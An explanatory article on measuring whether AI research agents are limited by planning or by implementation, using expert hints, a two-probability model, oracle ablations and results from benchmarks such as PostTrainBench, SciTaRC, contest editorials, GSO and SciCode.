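# Giving AI research agents expert plans or hints to separate planning from implementation

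## Research agents, plans and the reason for separating them

A research agent is a language model that uses code and other tools over many steps to carry out a research task. It looks up earlier work, proposes an idea, writes the programs, runs the experiments and uses the results to choose its next step. Machine learning suits such agents well because its experiments are computer programs. When an agent does badly, it may have picked a poor idea or failed to implement a good one. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by giving the agent an expert's plan and measuring how much its score rises.

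A language model alone only produces text. The scaffold is the software that lets it act. It shows the model the current state of the work, runs the commands in the model's reply, and adds the output to the record before the next round. The scaffold can matter as much as the model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max in two scaffolds on the same tasks, and it scored 19.7% in one and 7.7% in the other. "Agent" therefore means the model and scaffold together, and a fair comparison keeps both the same.

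### One task from start to finish

PostTrainBench is a benchmark for post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw language model, good only at continuing text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems. Each task pairs a small raw model with a test, for example in mathematics or programming. The agent has ten hours on one graphics processor to train the model, with internet access but no starter code, training data or recommended settings. Its score is the trained model's result on the test.

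Interpreting that number requires a baseline and a reference solution. The baseline is the result without the agent's work, which averages 7.5% for the raw models. The reference solution is the human-made method that researchers compare the agent with. Here it is the official instruction-following versions of the same models, which score 51.1%. The best agent of March 2026 reached 23.2%. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026), a system of several cooperating agents, had reached 39.0%. Dividing by the reference gives a normalised score, which rose from 0.45 to 0.76. The comparison is slightly uneven because the official teams used thousands of processor hours to train general ability, while an agent trains for a single test. On a test of calling software functions, one agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's official version.

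Rank and colleagues present a condensed version of one run. Claude Opus 4.5, in the scaffold Claude Code, had to improve the raw Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test in which a model completes short Python functions from a description. The agent wrote itself a seven-item list, checked the clock, and tested the unmodified model on 20 problems. The model solved none of them. The agent then searched the web for a set of programming exercises with solutions and wrote a training script. The script used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. A filter removed exercises containing any of more than 70 function names from the test.

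The agent first planned to train on 203,178 examples for two passes, but the command timed out after five hours and 43 minutes, with 38% of the work done. With just under four hours left, the agent completed a smaller run of one pass over 20,000 examples. The evaluation then crashed because it was missing a configuration file, which Gemma 3 needs because it handles more than text. The agent downloaded the file, and the model scored 28.7%. In the remaining time, the agent ran one more round of training, with two passes over 30,000 examples, and submitted a model that scored 37.3%.

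### Where the plan ends

The plan in this run was to train the model to imitate public programming exercises, using LoRA and leaving out whatever resembles the test. An expert could have written that without running any code. Here, a plan is a statement of what to try (the idea, method or direction) without working code. Implementation is everything needed to turn the plan into a valid result: coding, debugging, running and checking. The missing configuration file was an implementation problem, because no insight into training methods would have supplied it.

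Other decisions are harder to classify as planning or implementation. "Two passes over 203,178 examples" reads like part of a plan, yet it failed for a practical reason that a short speed test would have exposed. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, is even harder to classify. If it is too high, training can destroy abilities the model already had, and if it is too low, ten hours of training change the model very little. An expert could reasonably specify the rate as part of the method, since some methods work only within a narrow range, or leave it to whoever runs the experiment to settle with a few short trials.

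Whether a detail counts as planning or implementation matters when someone writes a plan for an agent. If the plan includes the learning rate, the score may rise because the agent did not have to tune it, and the experimenter will wrongly credit the idea. This is leakage, where a hint meant to convey only the idea also contains implementation detail. If the plan omits the learning rate, a sound idea can look bad because the agent chose a poor value. The boundary is also unclear in human research. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research institute Epoch AI. They distinguished high-level planning of research directions from detailed planning of experiments, and they disagreed about how formulaic the detailed part is.

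### Why the final score is not enough

The official versions of the four models average 71.5% on HumanEval, far above the agent's 37.3%. Two explanations fit the run, and the score is not enough to tell them apart. Bad execution may have caused the gap, since more than half of the agent's ten hours went into a training run that produced nothing usable. Or the method, imitation, may have been too weak. Reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for each program that passes its tests, might have gone further, but the agent never tried it.

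Reading the logs helps only in part. Rank and colleagues examined the training scripts of all their agents and found that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only agents built on Claude models used reinforcement learning, Sonnet 4.6 in 33% of tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Some task folders held as many as ten versions of a script, most of which refined the data and settings but kept the same method. *TrainExplorer* calls this habit "strategy lock-in" and attributes it to agents relying on what the model already knows, which favours familiar methods.

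The agent's narrow choice of methods could reflect weak implementation rather than poor planning. An agent that can expect a reinforcement learning run to crash or exceed its ten-hour limit is right to avoid it. The logs are clearer at the bottom of the table, where many runs of Qwen3 Max stopped within three hours without a valid model to submit.

### Handing over the plan

To separate planning from implementation, researchers run the same agent on the same task with and without a hint, which can be any part of a plan, from one sentence to a full paper. The rise is the score of the hinted runs minus the score of the unaided runs. If the plan is good and the agent follows it, any remaining shortfall comes from implementation. A large rise suggests that the agent could do the work but lacked the idea. A small rise can also come from an agent too weak to use any plan, because the chance of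 success is roughly the chance of having a good plan multiplied by the chance of implementing it. Researchers want to find the binding limitation, which is the ability whose improvement would raise the score most.

Studies use four designs. In the simplest, researchers give the agent an expert's plan and compare its results with and without the plan. In the HumanEval task, the plan might be to follow the imitation stage with reinforcement learning on programs that pass their tests.

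A second design varies how detailed the plan is. The agent might receive only the words "use reinforcement learning", a paragraph on how to define the reward, or a full recipe with settings. If the score improves only when the plan includes the settings, the agent probably didn't lack the idea.

Researchers can also vary whether a human expert, another model, or the agent itself writes the plan. Any plan may help a little by keeping a long run organized, so comparing plans from different sources shows how much of the improvement comes from expertise. A placebo hint, which adds text but no useful idea, serves the same purpose.

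The fourth design splits the agent into two models, one that plans and one that codes. The experimenters change the planner and keep the coder fixed, so differences in score come from the plans, at least to the extent that this particular coder can carry them out.

*TrainExplorer* uses a design roughly similar to this last one. One of its agents draws up candidate strategies from a library of over 300 papers, and others choose among them, write the code and analyse the results. On the smallest of the four raw models, the full system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the planning stage and 34.2% with planning but without the rule that each experiment changes only one component. Planning therefore added about five points and the rule about three and a half, though these figures deserve some caution. The library entries include experimental set-ups and results as well as ideas, which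 could cause leakage, and Rank and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.8 to 4.5 points between repeated runs of the same agent on the whole benchmark.

### Two hypotheses about the limit

The position paper *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that implementation is the limit. It argues that language models already produce highly novel ideas and that the "fundamental bottleneck" is carrying out the experiments to verify them. It cites benchmark results from 2024 and 2025. On SciReplicate-Bench, where agents turn algorithm descriptions from published papers into code, the best agent's code worked in 39% of tasks. On PaperBench, where agents replicate whole papers, OpenAI's o1 earned 43.4% of the credit for writing code, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 1.8% of the credit for getting the code to run and 0.7%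 for matching the published results.

Those last figures come from different models, so the drop between them is not a clean measurement. A bigger problem is that both benchmarks supply the plan, in the form of a published method. They show that implementation was poor at the time, but not that it was the main limitation, because nobody measured how the same agents would have done with their own ideas. The paper's other main evidence is a language model's review of 28 AI-written papers. The review found experimental weaknesses in all 28, but it also raised concerns about novelty in 89% of them, which casts some doubt on the claim that good ideas are plentiful.

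The scores are also out of date. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), an account of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents at OpenAI completed without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so agents can still fail to implement a good idea that depends on such code. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

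The rival hypothesis is that planning is, or soon will be, the limit. The eight people Owen interviewed in 2024 already expected this. They differed widely on pace. Two thought that within five years agents would implement experiments from a researcher's description in plain language, while one regarded a productivity gain of 20 to 50% as an extremely optimistic upper bound. But they agreed that automation over those five years would centre on coding and debugging, and that creating hypotheses and analysing results would be automated later. These are only forecasts, but if the order is right, ideas should become scarcer than the ability to implement them as agents get better at coding.

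*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests the ideas themselves more directly. Agents built on six language models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, and the researchers compared these with papers that humans published in 2026. A language model judged whether a proposal and a paper agreed on the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For a baseline, the researchers scored the human papers against one another in the same way. The proposals scored about 18% as high as the human papers on ideas and 26% as high on the literature they cited.

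Proposals matched the human papers far more often on the problem than on the approach. One 2026 paper deals with models that consist of many sub-networks, or "experts", and lose time fetching them from slow memory. It retrains the part that selects experts to favour recently used ones. A proposal from Qwen3.8-27B addressed the same problem without changing the model, by adding software to predict which experts would be needed and fetch them early. Another Qwen3.8-27B proposal did arrive at the human approach. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in turning a recognised problem into a concrete approach. If so, a hint that names only a direction should help an agent less than one that describes the method.

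The evidence for that conclusion is uneven. Human papers also rarely share an approach. In machine learning systems, 28% of papers matched another paper on the problem and 4% matched on the approach. Relative to that baseline, Llama 4 Scout's match rate was lower by about the same proportion for every part of the idea, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worst on research plans, where almost nothing matched. Matching human ideas also doesn't guarantee quality, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most but expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest. None of the six was a top model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

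The expert review is the stronger evidence that the models are limited in planning. Eleven reviewers scored 192 documents without knowing which came from a model. On a 100-point scale, the models' proposals scored 4 points lower than the human papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. Proposals with no human counterpart scored lowest on expected success, which counts against the idea that the models had found good directions that people overlooked.

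OpenAI researchers have mixed views on how long such a gap will last. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that interviewees criticised the agents' research judgment and said humans had come up with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. They also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that humans would keep their edge in ideas.

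However, the reviewers guessed at expected success from reading the proposals and ran none of them. A fair trial would need the same agent to carry out both the human plans and the machine-written ones.

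## What a rise in the score can show: the arithmetic

A model with two probabilities shows what the success rates from such a trial can establish. Let *d* be the chance that the agent's own plan is sound, meaning that a correct implementation would succeed. Let *e* be the chance that the agent implements a sound plan correctly. An unaided run needs both, so it succeeds with probability *d* × *e*. If an expert supplies a plan that is certain to be sound, only the implementation can go wrong, so the chance of success is *e*. If a perfect coder carries out the agent's own plan, only the plan can go wrong, so the chance of success is *d*.

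The model assumes that every run either succeeds or fails, and that an unsound plan never succeeds, however good the code. It also assumes that the expert's plan is always sound and that the agent follows it. The agent plans only once, at the start, whereas the agent in the HumanEval run revised its plan by cutting its training set after the first attempt timed out. The assumption most likely to fail in practice is probably that the agent implements an expert's plan exactly as well as a sound plan of its own.

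### Weak planners and weak coders

A weak planner with *d* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5 would succeed in 10% of runs unaided. An expert's plan would raise that to 50%, while perfect coding would raise it only to 20%. The rise from the plan is large because planning is what mainly holds this agent back.

A weak coder with *d* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.1 succeeds in 5% of runs unaided. An expert's plan doubles that rate to 10%, while perfect coding would raise it tenfold, to 50%. If a paper reported only the doubling, a reader could easily conclude that the agent was short of ideas, when its coding limited it more.

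In general, the rise from an expert's plan is *e* − *de*, or *e*(1 − *d*). It is large only when the agent plans badly and codes well. An agent with *d* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.02 produces nine bad plans out of ten, yet good plans would add less than two percentage points, because it rarely implements even a good plan successfully. So a small rise can't show that an agent plans well.

Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, turns this into a rule for testing any system made of several parts. If replacing a part with a perfect version raises the score, that part was a bottleneck. If the score doesn't change, the result is "unresolved", because a later part may be failing to use the improvement. Alzahrani's example is a program that allocates investments in a simulated market and contains no language model. One part estimates whether the market is in a boom, a stagnation or a crisis, and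 the next part uses that estimate to generate possible future returns. Although the estimates were poor, replacing them with the true state of the market made no detectable difference to performance. The generator was losing most of the information, reproducing only 29% of the true difference in average returns between booms and crises. Similarly, an expert's plan may not raise a research agent's score if the agent is too weak at coding to implement it.

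The term "binding limitation" also has an exact meaning in this model. Perfect coding adds *d*(1 − *e*) to the success rate, and perfect planning adds *e*(1 − *d*). Perfect planning therefore adds *e* − *d* more than perfect coding, so planning is the binding limitation when *d* is smaller than *e*, and coding is when *e* is smaller than *d*. The same test works for small improvements, because one extra percentage point of *d* adds *e* points to the success rate, and one extra point of *e* adds *d*. It doesn't work for proportional improvements, because raising either probability by 10% of its current value raises the success rate by 10%, so neither ability is binding. The definition also leaves out how hard each ability is to improve, so the binding limitation may not be the easier one to fix.

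The binding limitation can also change. If the weak coder's *e* rises from 0.1 to 0.6 while *d* stays at 0.5, planning becomes the binding limitation even though it hasn't got any worse. The researchers Owen interviewed expected this shift.

If the assumptions hold, an experimenter can calculate both probabilities from the two success rates: *e* is the hinted rate, and *d* is the unaided rate divided by the hinted rate. Planning is the bigger limitation when *d* is less than *e*, which happens when the unaided rate is less than the square of the hinted rate. If a plan doubles success from 5% to 10%, *d* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.1, which points to coding as the bigger limitation. If success doubles from 40% to 80%, *d* is still 0.5 but *e* is 0.8, which points to planning. Studies that publish only the ratio or only the rise leave out the success rates a reader needs to make this comparison.

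### When agents implement other people's plans worse

An agent may be better at implementing its own plans than an expert's. Its own plans tend to use methods it knows how to code, while an expert may ask for something unfamiliar or leave out steps that seem obvious. Suppose that *d* = 0.5, so half of the agent's plans are bad, and that the agent succeeds with 60% of its own sound plans but only 30% of the expert's. Its success rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 unaided and also 0.30 with the hint. Because the score doesn't rise, someone applying the simple model would wrongly conclude that *d* = 1. The simple model can also underestimate *d*, if the expert's plan is easier to implement than the agent's own or contains leakage.

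*SciTaRC* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of such a handicap on a simpler task. Its 371 questions require a language model to work out an answer from tables in scientific papers, often by looping over many entries and comparing averages. Each question comes with a step-by-step plan written by a person. Four open-weight models answered the questions directly, then with their own plan, and then with the human plan, with both plans in the same fixed format. The largest model, Qwen3-80B, scored 49.3% directly, 41.8% with its own plan and 49.1% with the human plan.

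With the human plan, the model scored no higher than when it answered directly, but 7.3 points higher than when it followed its own plan in the same format. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between these results to a "compliance cost", in which a rigid plan disrupts reasoning that the model would otherwise manage. The second comparison better measures the human plan's content because the model has to follow a written plan in both conditions.

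Wang and colleagues still conclude that execution is the main limit, and the arithmetic supports them. *d* is about 0.85 (41.8 divided by 49.1), well above the *e* of 0.49. If the plans behind the direct answers were as sound as the written ones, removing the loss from complying with a written plan would raise *e* to about 0.58 (49.3 divided by 0.85), still below *d*. For the other three models, the same method gives *d* between 0.77 and 0.84 and *e* between 0.28 and 0.46. However, these are fairly small models answering questions about tables, so the figures are weak evidence about research agents.

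*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes a check closer to research. In this benchmark, a model or a human expert designs machine-learning experiments and a fixed coding agent implements them. To test whether a planner cut off from the code does worse than one agent doing both jobs, Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 4.8 both ways, using the same model as the coder. Its efficiency in using computing time, relative to the best human expert on each task, was 0.84 with the roles split and 0.80 with one agent. Splitting the roles did not visibly lower the score, though the ratio between the two results could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.69 to 1.67. The test also doesn't show whether a human's plans would transfer as well, since the planner and coder were the same model and might be expected to suit each other.

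### All four combinations

The way to avoid assuming equal implementation is to measure it. A full two-by-two design crosses the agent's and the expert's plans with the agent's and the expert's implementation. If the expert never fails at either job, the simple model predicts these success rates:

| | Agent implements | Expert implements |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's plan, weak planner** | 0.10 | 0.20 |
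| **Expert's plan, weak planner** | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **Agent's plan, weak coder** | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| **Expert's plan, weak coder** | 0.10 | 1.00 |

For the weak planner, the gap in success between the agent working alone and the expert working alone is 0.90. How much of that gap is attributed to planning and how much to coding depends on which the experimenter replaces first. Replacing the plan first raises success from 0.10 to 0.50, and adding expert coding raises it to 1.00, so planning accounts for 0.40 and coding for 0.50. Replacing the coder first raises success from 0.10 to 0.20, and adding the expert plan raises it to 1.00, so coding accounts for 0.10 and planning for 0.80.

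This happens because some runs fail at both planning and implementation. Out of 100 runs with the weak planner, 10 succeed, 40 have a bad plan that the agent would have coded correctly, and 10 have a good plan that it codes badly. In the remaining 40, the plan is bad and the agent would have failed to code even a good one. Those 40 runs succeed only when both the planner and the coder are replaced, so whichever is replaced second gets credit for all of them.

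Examining failures one at a time has the same problem. *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng's guide for engineers, describes a program that finds a cat in a picture and then identifies its breed. For each wrong answer, the engineer gives the breed classifier a perfect outline of the cat. If the answer is now right, the engineer attributes the error to the cat detector, and if it is still wrong, to the classifier. This procedure assigns every error to exactly one part, but only because it assigns an error to the later part whenever both parts failed. Applied to the weak planner's 90 failures, it would attribute 40 to planning and 50 to coding.

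Wang and colleagues used the opposite convention to sort 98 wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. They classified each answer by the earliest mistake the model could not recover from, and attributed 73% to misunderstanding the question. They note that those answers may also contain later errors. By this convention, 80 of the weak planner's 90 failures would count as planning failures, twice as many as an expert's plan would turn into successes.

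Economists face this problem when they divide a change in inequality among several causes. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) note that when causes combine non-linearly, the contribution of each often depends on the order in which the analyst removes them. They recommend the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a cause's contribution over every possible order. They build on *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013), which extended the method to inequality. For the weak planner, the averages are 0.60 for planning and 0.30 for coding, which add up to 0.90, but a developer who perfects only the planning will gain 0.40 rather than 0.60.

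If gains are measured as ratios, the order in which expert help is added doesn't matter. For the weak planner, an expert's plan multiplies success by five and expert coding multiplies it by two. For the weak coder, the plan multiplies success by two and the coding by ten. The order doesn't matter because the model multiplies *d* by *e*, but this fails when the agent implements other people's plans worse than its own. In the example with a zero rise, the expert's plan multiplies success by one when the agent codes and by two when the expert does. A full two-by-two experiment can show this difference, which can't be seen by comparing only hinted and unaided runs.

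Filling in the expert's column takes a lot of skilled work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each implementing a randomly assigned idea about language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Other researchers then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The human ideas scored 3.97 out of 10 overall and the agent's scored 3.41, but the difference isn't statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point.

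Reviewers had scored the agent's ideas higher before anyone implemented them, 5.38 against 4.60, so expert opinion of a proposal is a poor substitute for *d*. But Si and colleagues measured only the effect of better planning when experts write the code. They had no agent implement the same ideas, so the agent's column of the table remains empty. Their implementers were also capable people with limited time, who fell some way short of the model's perfect coder.

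### Earlier work on replacing one part of a system

The method is older than language-model agents. In machine learning, an ablation removes one part of a system to measure how much the rest depends on it. An oracle ablation instead replaces the part with an oracle, which always gives the right output. In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, slides for a Stanford course, Ng uses removal to explain how a system became better than a simple baseline, and perfect replacements to explain why it still falls short of perfect performance.

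Ng illustrates the second with an invented face-recognition system that is 85% accurate. Substituting correct outputs one stage after another raises accuracy to 85.1% after background removal, 91% after face detection, 95% after locating the eyes, and eventually 100% with the final classifier. Ng concludes that face detection and eye location offer the most room for improvement. The final classifier adds only the last three points in this order, but replacing its output first would have added all 15, because its output is the system's answer.

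People can also serve as the oracle. *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors* (Parikh and Zitnick, 2011) studied a program that locates people in photographs by extracting visual features, detecting body parts, checking how the parts fit together and discarding duplicate detections. Parikh and Zitnick paid online workers to do one or more consecutive stages in the program's place. On the harder of two image sets, the automatic program scored 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Having people detect the body parts raised scores by as much as 0.24, while having them judge how the parts fit together made no consistent difference. *Human-Machine CRFs for Identifying Bottlenecks in Holistic Scene Understanding* (Mottaghi, Fidler and colleagues, 2014) later applied the approach to programs that interpret whole scenes.

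Parikh and Zitnick gave the workers only the information the program had. Workers who identified body parts saw small patches of images in random order, so they couldn't guess a foot from the leg above it. An expert who writes a plan for an agent rarely works under such a restriction, and may even know which method eventually succeeded. Presentation also mattered. *Human-Debugging of Machines* reports that people who classified images from the program's numerical features scored 34% when the numbers appeared as coloured bars and 50% when the same numbers appeared as a heat map. The wording of an expert's plan could plausibly affect an agent's score too.

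*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) tested human corrections to the parts of a photo-captioning system, both separately and together. In this system, a detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model composed candidate captions from those words, and a ranker chose the best one. Without corrections, people found 57.8% of the captions satisfactory. Correcting the detector's output raised this to 68.0%, correcting the language model's raised it to 59.3%, and correcting the ranker's raised it to 73.6%. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9%. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranker.

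The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from all three corrections together. If the stages had multiplied like *d* and *e*, the joint gain would have been well above the sum. A caption can be partly right, and a good ranker can make up for some earlier mistakes. The gains for research agents may also fall somewhere between adding and multiplying, because an agent that sees a bad result can sometimes abandon the plan that led to it.

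Some corrections made captions worse. The detector had wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When people removed the word, the language model produced a caption about a person, because it rated a bear in glasses as improbable. The model worked better with the faulty input it usually received. A better plan could likewise lower an agent's score if it leads the agent away from methods it can handle.

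### Graded scores and the share of the gap closed

Most research tasks produce a graded score instead of success or failure, and there is no natural maximum to compare it with. Researchers can use the reference solution as the upper end and calculate the share of the gap closed:

(hinted score − unaided score) / (reference score − unaided score)

The share and the raw rise can rank agents differently. Suppose the reference solution scores 80, and a hint takes one agent from 20 to 50 and a more capable agent from 60 to 75. The less capable agent gained more points, 30 compared with 15. But it closed only half of its gap to the reference score, while the more capable agent closed three quarters. The rankings differ because the share divides each agent's rise by its original gap.

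The two measures differ because the share is measured from each agent's own unaided score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn) instead uses a fixed starting point, the score of a deliberately weak solution. It subtracts that score from the agent's score and divides the result by the difference between the best human expert's score and the weak solution's. This scale makes scores comparable across tasks without changing which agent gained more on a given task.

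The share depends on whether planning or coding is replaced first, so it can't be read as the portion of the shortfall that poor planning caused. In the simple model, where the reference is certain success, an expert's plan closes 44% of the weak planner's gap (0.40 out of 0.90) and 5% of the weak coder's when planning is replaced first. If coding were replaced first, planning would account for 89% of the weak planner's gap.

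The share is also unreliable when the unaided score is close to the reference. If an agent scores 78 against a reference of 80, one extra point closes half the gap, and ordinary noise between runs could produce that. When the unaided score is above the reference, an improvement gives a negative share. If a hint had raised the PostTrainBench agent's score on function calling from 89% to 91%, against the reference of 67%, the share would be −9%. Small gaps can also distort an average of shares. An agent that closes one point of a two-point gap on one task and five points of a 50-point gap on another has an average share of 30%, but it has closed only 12% of the two gaps combined.

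The agent must also be able to reach the reference. The official models in PostTrainBench had far more computing time, so an agent might not match them in ten hours even with a perfect plan and perfect code. Alzahrani measured a similar effect in the simulated market by varying what an investor with perfect knowledge of the market's state was allowed to do. When the investor could only switch between two fixed portfolios, the knowledge improved the ratio of return to risk by 0.07 ± 0.08, which is no clear benefit. When the investor could hold a different mix of assets in each state, the improvement was 0.28 ± 0.08. An expert's plan can likewise seem to have no value if the agent's time limit or tools rule out the method it recommends.

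## Algorithm sketches and expert notes in programming and scientific computing

Programming contests nearly meet the assumptions of the two-probability model. The problem setter already knows a correct algorithm and can explain it without code, and a program either passes all the tests or fails. The success rate of models given this explanation is therefore a fairly direct estimate of *e*, the chance of implementing a sound plan correctly.

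### Programming contests

*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy et al., 2026) tested 19 language models on 83 problems collected from university-level contests and exams held between 2017 and 2025. Each problem came with its full set of tests and an editorial, an explanation of the algorithm by the problem's setter or tester. The models attempted the problems in three ways: from the problem statement alone, after writing their own editorial, and with the expert's editorial. They had one attempt each time and couldn't run their programs before submitting them.

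On average, the models solved 23.2% of the problems from the statement alone, 23.1% with their own editorials and 37.7% with the expert's. Writing an editorial first made no difference on average, so the improvement must come from what the experts wrote. Even with a correct algorithm, the models failed on 62% of the problems. GPT-5, the best of them, solved 56 of the 83 problems from the statement alone and 69 with the expert's editorials. Eleven of the 14 it still couldn't solve were in the hardest third.

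The table gives the results for six of the models, with *d* (the chance that the model's own plan is sound) and *e* calculated from the first and third columns.

| Model | Statement alone | Own editorial | Expert's editorial | *d* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| o3 | 51.8% | 45.8% | 63.9% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% | 0.60 | 0.72 |
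| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.0% | 2.4% | 15.7% | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Planning limits Claude Sonnet 4 more than coding does. The reverse is true for o3 and Llama, and the two limits are almost equal for GPT-5. These values of *d* are probably too high, because the calculation pools easy and hard problems and gives most weight to the ones a model can code. Calculating *d* separately for each third of the problems by difficulty gives Claude Sonnet 4 values of 0.47, 0.31 and 0, which average about 0.25 instead of the pooled 0.35.

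DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with its own editorials than with the expert's, which is inconsistent with the simple model. The expert editorials assume the reader knows the standard contest techniques, whereas the models' editorials are longer and spell out the steps. Hadhoud and colleagues also gave three weaker models editorials written by stronger models, and some of these helped more than the expert's. So models given a correct algorithm may sometimes fail because they don't understand a terse explanation of it.

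A medallist from the international programming olympiad also checked 22 editorials by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 from one contest. These checks measure both probabilities directly, though on a small sample with a single judge. Fifteen editorials were correct, so *d* was 0.68. Twelve of those 15 led to programs that passed, so *e* was 0.80. None of the seven incorrect editorials led to a passing program, which matches the model's assumption. Deciding whether a fault lay in the plan or the code still required judgement. For a problem about shapes made of grid squares, DeepSeek-R1 described a sound method but scanned the whole grid instead of just the shape's boundary, which would make the program too slow. The medallist counted this as a fault in the plan, but another judge could reasonably call it poor implementation.

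In an earlier study, *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) placed more importance on ideas. They introduced PlanSearch, which generates many different plans for a problem before writing any code. To test whether a good plan was enough, they had GPT-4o attempt contest problems 1,000 times each and kept the problems it solved at least once. A language model then turned a working program into a short description in words, and GPT-4o-mini received this sketch with the problem. Even a sketch of about ten tokens (words or parts of words) raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate significantly.

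In a second experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote five sketches of its own for each of 75 problems and then 25 programs from each sketch. Once the sketch was fixed, success rates moved towards either 0% or 100%. Wang, Cassano and colleagues conclude that most of the variation in success depends on whether the idea is correct. That may be too strong, because nobody checked the sketches independently, and a sound sketch that GPT-4o-mini couldn't code would also score 0%. The choice of problems also favours the conclusion, because the first experiment left out every problem that GPT-4o never solved, which probably removed many that are hard to code even with the right idea.

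### Making existing software faster

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives agents tasks closer to ordinary engineering than contest programs, which are short and written from scratch. It uses 102 cases in which an expert made a piece of open-source software run faster. The agent receives the code from before the expert's change and a test that measures its speed, and has three hours to work. It succeeds if its version still gives correct results and runs at least 95% as fast as the expert's.

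Nobody had written plans for these tasks, so the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the expert's code change and had it describe the strategy and the changes to make in particular files. It wrote five plans for each task. An agent built on the same model then started from the original code with a plan to follow. The plan is sound because it describes a change that worked. It also contains some leakage, because it names the files, so the agent doesn't have to find out which part of a large codebase is slow.

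Even with a plan, the agent succeeded in only 5.7% of single attempts, compared with about 2% in one set of single-attempt runs without a plan. With five attempts per task, the plans improved the success rate by 9%. The unaided rate is well above the square of the hinted rate (about 0.3%), so coding was the bigger limitation by the two-probability model's rule, although differences of a few tasks are too small to estimate *d* precisely.

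The failures of unaided agents also support this. Given ten attempts, o4-mini solved 21.4% of the tasks that needed changes only in Python and 4.0% of those that needed lower-level languages such as C. It often avoided C even where the expert had changed C code. Asked to speed up one operation in NumPy, a numerical library, it looked through the C files that implement the operation, then wrote a Python function to override it.

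Newer models do much better. GSO (2025) later reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, over four times what o4-mini managed with a plan taken from the answer. Better planning alone couldn't have produced this score. In the simple model, an unaided agent never succeeds more often than *e*, so Opus 4.5's *e* must be at least 0.25, compared with about 0.06 for o4-mini. The exact scores need some caution because Chen, Sun and colleagues warn in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* that unstable running times and each benchmark's scoring rules can distort results on GSO and two similar benchmarks.

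### Notes written by scientists

In scientific computing, an agent may fail because it doesn't know the science. *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) turned research code from 16 scientific fields into 80 problems. Each problem asks for several functions, and a model solves it only if every function passes its tests. Scientists also wrote optional background notes. For a problem about tiny particles held in place by light, the notes start from the forces between the particles and derive the equations the program must compute.

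All ten models in the original study did better with the notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, solved 4.6% of the 65 test problems without the notes and 12.3% with them, which still left 57 unsolved. At face value, *d* was 0.37 and *e* only 0.12, so coding looked like the main obstacle.

Much of that obstacle may have been in the tests. For *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), specialists checked every test problem and found 263 defects, 192 of which caused the tests to reject correct programs. Some reference answers were wrong, and others depended on a convention, such as the sign of a result, that the problem didn't state. The researchers dropped one problem because it had no unique answer. Of the remaining 64, 58 had at least one defect that could make a correct program fail. Given the scientists' notes both times, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 23.4% of the problems under the original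 tests and 92.2% under the corrected ones. Anyone using only the original tests would have attributed most of that difference to the model's coding.

Hu and colleagues also repeated the comparison on the corrected problems, testing five recent models with and without notes. The last two columns show the two-probability model applied to their results.

| Model | Without notes | With notes | *d* | *e* |
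|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.6% | 90.6% | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51.6% | 87.5% | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.8% | 78.1% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
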